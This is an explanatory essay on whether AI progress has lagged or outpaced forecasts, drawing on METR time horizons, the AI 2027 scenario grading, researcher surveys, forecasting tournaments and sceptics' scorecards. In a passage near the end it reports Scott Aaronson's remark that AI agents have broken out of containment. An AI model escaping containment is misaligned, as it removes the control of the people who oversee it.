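# Whether AI progress has been slower than expected, and what that means for the time to respond

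## What it means for progress to be slower than expected

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence since the field began, but before the 2010s few gave dates and numbers that others could later check. Some people think AI has repeatedly fallen short of forecasts, and that society therefore has more time to prepare than the warnings suggest. Others think AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. The disagreement affects how soon to start on safeguards, meaning technical, company and legal measures to prevent serious harm from AI.

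The modern period begins in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, most of the field had adopted deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. OpenAI trained increasingly large transformers on internet text, including GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022.

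From 2024 developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and in 2025 they turned them into agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to work through a task in many steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the change by measuring the length of the software tasks a model can finish about half the time, counted in the time they take a person. GPT-2 managed tasks of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, managed tasks of about two hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) brought METR's measurements up to November 2026. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage tasks of about a human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

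### Whose forecast, of which measure, over which period

Progress can look fast and still be slower than expected. The claim compares two speeds, but people who make it usually state only one. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people rarely specify their theories of AI progress in enough detail to be tested. Brundage also pointed out that even "the state of the art" is ambiguous, since the same algorithm performs differently on a home computer and on the world's largest cluster. "Slower than expected" becomes a claim that someone can check once the speaker names a forecast, a measure and a period.

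Whether AI progress in 2025 was slower than forecasters expected depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what happened with predictions that the AI Digest, a publication about AI, collected from 421 people. Progress was slower than they expected on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for scoring AI systems) made of 500 real programming problems. The median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was 88%, and the actual best was 80.9%. But AI revenue grew much faster than they expected. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

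Whether AI progress has been slower than expected can also depend on whose forecast is used. Progress was faster than the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated to do so for tasks of about 12 hours, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

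That same February, AI progress was slower than a different forecast had predicted. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, reaching superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, grades the scenario with a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by a reference speed, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the aggregate at about 0.65.

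By August, the group's estimate had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of that rise may come from changes to the list of predictions rather than from faster AI progress, since the group had dropped older items, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been well behind. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used another measure, how much AI speeds up AI development, and concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's latest estimates are right.

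Even when the forecast, the measure and the period are all named, the result can depend on which version of the forecast is used as the reference line. The February grading compares METR's data on coding tasks with two versions of the *AI 2027* forecast. The multiplier is 1.04 against a central run of the group's model and 0.66 against the curve the group originally drew on its graph, which contained an error.

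Progress can also be measured against a past trend instead of a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's speed with an earlier trend. Lifland and colleagues report the result as about twice the historical rate, and say that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. But a multiplier of 2 relative to a past trend would not contradict one of 0.65 relative to a forecast, because progress can run at twice its old speed and still lag a forecast that assumed it would triple.

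### The measures

A single benchmark is easy to understand, but it soon stops being useful for tracking progress, because once models solve nearly all its tasks, their scores can barely rise. Two other measures are meant to avoid this problem.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and found it doubling about every seven months. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human *t* hours, the fitted chance that the model succeeds has the form

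p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × 0.25^(1/b), so with b = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

People often misread a time horizon of eight hours. It refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works alone, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any eight-hour job, because the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of someone new to the project.

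Long time horizons are also hard to measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

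A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recommends it for studying trends because it does not max out the way single benchmarks do. But a single score can hide differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A high score also does not guarantee that a model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

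### Dates and probabilities

Long-range forecasts usually concern a milestone rather than a score. The common one in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Small changes in how the milestone is worded can shift the forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labor were 69 years apart.

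A forecast date can also be either a median or a mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, and the median is 2030, the first year in which the running total passes 50%. If 2027 goes by without the milestone, the forecaster has not been proved wrong, because they gave that outcome an 80% chance.

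Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had already told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team's own medians therefore implied a multiplier below 1 against the scenario.

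For yes-or-no questions the usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey included questions on whether OpenAI's official risk levels would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both rose:

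Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16  
Chemical to nuclear: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

A third question, on how far models can act autonomously, had a forecast of 65% and also resolved yes. The average Brier score over all three is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout, though three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Squaring the errors also removes their sign, so a reader can tell from a poor Brier score that the forecaster was wrong, but not whether AI progress was faster or slower than forecast.

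### Speed, arrival date and time to respond

Arguments about whether there is "more time" tend to conflate the speed of progress, the date a capability arrives, and the time to respond. The time to respond is the period from now, or from a clear warning, until the capability arrives.

Slower progress delays the arrival date. When *AI 2027* came out, the start of 2027 was 21 months away. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, the same progress takes 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. But an arrival date can also move without any change in speed. The lowest grade in the February review, 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the scenario's authors told the blog Second Thoughts that the group had overestimated uplift at the outset. It then grew about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting level.

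The arrival date also depends on what counts as arrival and on what people decide to do. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and these may be years apart. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed development, the capability would arrive later than forecast, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

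The time to respond depends on today's date as well as the forecast. Suppose someone in January 2025 expected a dangerous capability to arrive in January 2027, and in December 2026 expects it in January 2028. The forecast has slipped by a year, but the time to respond has fallen from 24 months to 13.

Whether 13 months is enough depends on the safeguard. Its lead time is how long it takes from the start of work until it is in force and effective, and it comes too late if

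arrival date < start date + lead time.

Suppose a law takes 30 months from the start of work to taking effect. If work begins in January 2027, the law takes effect in July 2029, six months too late for a capability that arrives in January 2029. If the capability slips to January 2030, the law is ready six months early. But if legislators respond to the slower progress by starting a year later, the law is six months late again. Nobody knows the arrival date, so in practice people are arguing about how likely a safeguard is to be late and how bad that would be.

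Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply. Cotra, however, revised her forecasts toward faster progress, and Epoch AI found that the median survey forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks. None of these assessments settles when to act. Someone who thinks progress has been slow may still want to start on safeguards now because they take a long time to put in place, and someone who expects rapid progress may prefer to wait for clearer evidence of the danger to avoid building the wrong safeguards.

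## The case that AI has fallen behind its forecasts

People who think AI lags its forecasts point to a pattern that goes back to the 1950s, in which researchers or company leaders predict when a major advance will come, the date passes, and a new date replaces it. Two of the most insistent critics, Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus, have put their own predictions on record. Brooks, a roboticist who entered the field in 1976 and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes that he has seen many cycles of hype and that "this time around is the craziest". Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since before ChatGPT that making language models larger will not make them reliable. If they are right, today's predicted dates for powerful AI deserve much less confidence.

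### Predictions before 2010

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected machines to start designing better machines in 1978, 16 years later, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human around 1994, 24 years later.

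Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for the same habit in a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A spreadsheet error led to their other finding, that experts forecast no differently from non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how each person justified the prediction, and that several people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups.

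The predictions still clustered after the correction. In Armstrong's recount, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 36% of all the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on general AI and 27% among other AI researchers. So the joke that AI is always twenty years away describes a real tendency, though most predictions fell outside that range.

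Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their original sources and found the record less damning than its reputation. Simon made his famous twenty-year forecast in a passage where he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. The most extreme quotation of the period, in which Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought that adult human-level machines were more than 50 years away.

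Muehlhauser also found that the over-optimism about human-level AI was mostly a single episode, from 1956 to about 1973, and researchers learned from it. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders, and in 1984 senior researchers warned of a coming "AI winter". Muehlhauser drew no strong conclusion from the collection as a whole, partly because about 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three groups of people.

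### Driverless cars, radiologists and robots

Forecasts from the 2010s are easier to check, because many named a product and a year. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by his reckoning none had come true.

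The services that exist are narrower than what executives promised, which was a car, often privately owned, that needed no human help. In 2025 Waymo, which Google owns, ran driverless taxis in five US cities, with roughly 1,800 cars by one estimate that August, and planned to reach ten cities by the end of 2026. Remote staff still help its cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents. General Motors shut down its competing service, Cruise, in December 2024. In summer 2026 Tesla's taxis still had a human in the car or in another car following it.

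In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a widely quoted forecast about radiology. He said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, grades this as missed. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, and the country still has a shortage of them. These figures show that the advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but they don't measure how well machines read scans, which is what Hinton's prediction was about.

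Robots have fallen short of even Brooks's expectations. The table lists some of his 2018 predictions and their status in 2026, mostly from his summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date given | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off within an area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looked much like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024; Brooks does not count it |
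| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo expected to reach ten by the end of the year |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No lab demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
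| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no repetitive patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Half met, in Brooks's view, because chatbots lacked lasting memory |

Brooks concludes that overall he was "a little too optimistic". This is better evidence for the slow-progress view than any executive's missed deadline, because many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, and he had nothing to gain from predicting early dates. Meanwhile, the head of one humanoid robot company was promising that its robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. Marcus predicted that in 2026 home robots would be "all demo and very little product".

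But the choice of entries biases the scorecard. Most give a date as "no earlier than" some year, so only an early arrival can refute them. A prediction of home robots "no earlier than 2030" would still be correct if the first one went on sale in 2090. Most entries also concern machines that move about in the physical world, and hardly any concern writing, programming or mathematics, where AI has since advanced most.

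Brooks predicted slower progress on driverless taxis than has occurred. He concedes that Waymo offers something that "looks and feels like" the service he had expected no earlier than 2032, eight years ahead of his date. He classes the case as "hemming and hawing" because remote staff help the cars and passengers cannot choose their stopping places quite as freely as with a human driver. Yet when he judged the 50-city prediction in summer 2026, he agreed to count services with remote operators. By that rule, the limit on stopping places is the only remaining reason not to count the 2032 prediction as wrong.

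He also judged his prediction about language models generously. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. He got the timing right, but language models are deep learning, as his own description of how they work shows.

### Company leaders on 2025

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Marcus replied with an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Musk had said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus had called his record with precise dates "spotty" in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to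 consider*. By the end of 2025 no system beat every person at everything, and AI Forecast Ledger marks Musk's 2024 prediction as missed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The same scorecard also marks this forecast as missed. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, had forecast that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses, and a year later he judged that he had been right. Altman's forecast is harder to judge than Musk's, because Altman wrote "may" and didn't say what would count as a material change.

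Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that the first forecast had not come true by its September 2025 deadline. Amodei later pointed to the high share of code that AI was writing inside Anthropic, but his original forecast was not limited to the company. A larger share of AI-written code also need not mean more software. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported on a study which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished programs, because people still had to review it all.

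### Why the dates slip

Critics give three overlapping reasons to expect the next forecasts to fail too, since past misses alone don't show that they will.

One explanation for the missed forecasts is that forecasters misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this argument in the 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. Chess takes people years of study, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. People walk through a cluttered room without thinking, so they overlook how much perception and balance it involves. No robot can dependably open an unfamiliar door and close it safely, though Brooks points out that a four-year-old can. Nor can any robot dependably do most of a delivery driver's job, which he says a nine-year-old could do if the parcels were light.

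Another reason is that people mistake demonstrations for products. Mitchell describes the fallacy of treating success on a narrow task as the first step toward general intelligence. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, was already warning of this "first-step fallacy". Brooks applies the point to humanoid robots that dance and somersault on stage, which their makers have trained on those exact moves and floors. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company filmed a humanoid stepping out of a van and leaving a parcel on a doorstep. Brooks says that seven years later, robots are not much closer to making such deliveries in practice.

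The third reason is rare cases. Suppose a car encounters ten situations per mile and handles 99.9% of them. A ten-mile demonstration will go perfectly about nine times in ten, but a fleet that drives 200,000 miles a day will get stuck 2,000 times a day. Brooks saw one such case outside his house, when a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. He had to stand in front of the car to keep it back. A human driver, he writes, would have understood the scene and turned around. Marcus has argued more generally since 1998 that neural networks do badly on cases unlike those in their training data.

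These explanations fit cars and robots well, but they fit on-screen tasks less well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can work out without instructions, so by these explanations machines should fail at it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, and 99% with a different software set-up. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance, but also called the result vindicating, because the model wrote out symbolic descriptions of each puzzle's rules and he had long argued that AI would need to work with symbols. He may well be right about symbols, but his forecasts of slow progress assumed that the industry's approach would not achieve this, and OpenAI's model did.

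### How the critics' own forecasts have done

Mitchell's paper explains why forecasts fail but gives no dates, so it can't be scored. Marcus has given many dates, and by his own count 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. Several were easy to satisfy, such as the prediction that a lack of reliability "will continue to haunt generative AI", which has no threshold to check. But he was right about AGI, and right that radiologists would keep their jobs. He admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", who put far more money into OpenAI than he had expected, and that he overstated how disillusioned people would become with AI in 2024.

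His most testable forecast dates from 2022, when he offered to bet against AGI by 2029. The Next Web (2022) printed five things that he said AI would still be unable to do in that year, and Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) turned them into the terms of the bet. In order, from the easiest for most people to the ones that need most expertise, they were:

1. follow a film and explain what is going on in it;
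2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
5. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus's fifth forecast now looks unlikely to survive its remaining three years. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The forecast has not strictly failed, because Marcus asked for arbitrary published proofs and Alpöge guided the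 models for months. The cooking task still looks far off. The order in which AI is mastering these tasks therefore supports Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks, although the proof undermines Marcus's date.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it would not generalize. Mathematics has Lean, a program that can check every step of a proof, and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof with the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which led to little else. His point about checking is serious, and it is still unclear how far such methods carry over to work that no program can check. The chess comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess,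 whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and draft documents.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) objects that sceptics keep changing the test. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the great open problems of mathematics should cause alarm. Both have now happened, and he compares the search for a new test after each result to a "shell game". The complaint fits some sceptics better than Marcus, who wrote his tests down years in advance. He also has a bet still open, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), on a set of tasks that includes writing legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

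### What a list of misses can prove

Most lists of failed predictions begin with predictions that were already famous, and predictions become famous by being bold. Suppose 100 people forecast when an event will happen, and their guesses are spread evenly from ten years too early to ten years too late. Their average error is zero, but the ten boldest guesses, those with the earliest dates, are all eight to ten years too early. AI Forecast Ledger is meant to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 it had marked four of its five settled forecasts as missed. The exception was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

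Many of the bold forecasters were raising money or selling a product, which gave them a reason to name early dates. Company leaders are therefore a poor sample of informed opinion, although the writer Benjamin Todd found that even their forecasts were only slightly early on the whole. Quieter people leave less of a record, and Muehlhauser suspects that many early researchers expected slow progress but saw no reason to publish a date.

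The record of forecasts of human-level AI has a further bias, which no choice of sample can remove. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, so the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database could only have failed in that direction. Forecasts that were too late can be identified only after the event. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved 14 years later, as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They remarked that its age suggested it was probably not about to be solved.

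Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for advanced AI over the past five years. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. Researchers can be wrong together, as they were in the 1960s, but if AI had kept falling short of what informed people expected, their forecasts should have moved later.

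Even when a forecast clearly misses its date, the predicted advance usually arrives later. A computer became the world's best chess player 30 years after Simon's deadline. Driverless taxis arrived years after the executives' dates, but eight years before the date Brooks gave. A city that put off writing rules for them because the deadlines of 2018 to 2021 were missed might have had the taxis on its streets before it had any rules.

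## The case that AI has moved faster than forecast

People who think AI has moved faster than forecast rely mainly on organised surveys and forecasting contests. The organisers put the same questions to dozens or thousands of people, choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and keep the cautious forecasts along with the bold ones. Since 2021, AI has usually done better on tests and in mathematics than the typical participant expected.

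### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the surveys from summer 2022, which 738 people answered, and October 2023, which 2,778 answered. Each person asked about high-level machine intelligence gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

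In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date barely changed in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for the full automation of labor moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

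The shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more trustworthy than the dates. Half the participants named years for fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and the other half named probabilities for fixed periods, such as 20 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. The wording therefore changed the forecasts more than developments in AI between the two surveys did. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them also require judgement. But AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, and even the 34-year figure was lower than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but participants from the four new venues gave similar answers.

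The revision suggests that researchers had seen more progress than they expected, but it doesn't show that their earlier forecast was wrong, because high-level machine intelligence has not arrived. The surveys also asked about specific tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper checked them on their blog, Planned Obsolescence. They found the 2016 forecasts reasonably accurate as a set, though games and robotics had advanced more slowly than researchers expected, and language and programming more quickly. The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. Researchers had thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

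The task forecasts also contain the strongest evidence against using these surveys to show that AI is ahead of schedule. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. Of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later expected dates. Slow progress in robotics may be part of the reason, since the surveys included folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race on two legs. Despite these delays, researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI sooner than they had in 2016.

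### Forecasts of test scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade, because each one is a number with a date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best AI score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

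One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer-science students had scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best model 6.9%. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to professional level. The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
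| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. Only the altered images were harder than they expected.

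The MATH miss was so large partly because of luck. Google published its record-setting model, Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But timing can't explain all of the surprise. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

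Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress than the contestants did, registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was slightly below his median and the MMLU result somewhat above it, both well within his range. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% compared with GPT-4's score of 86.4%. After a large miss, some people learned within a year to expect faster progress, but others did not.

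A larger comparison began the same summer, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, and others were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others in the tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that did occur, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

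| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who gives many events a 10% chance should see some of them happen, so one unlikely result proves little. Here all four happened. The four are linked, because a better language model raises several scores at once. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers. But however closely they are linked, that chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% on the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6% on the experts'. The superforecasters almost certainly underestimated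 AI progress, whereas the experts may just have been unlucky.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters were closer on climate technology, for example, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may lean towards rapid change in their own fields, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The climate results show that these forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general.

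In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about AI every month. Everyone on the panel had seen ChatGPT and its successors by then, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of their forecasts were still far more modest than company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence.

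In one round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

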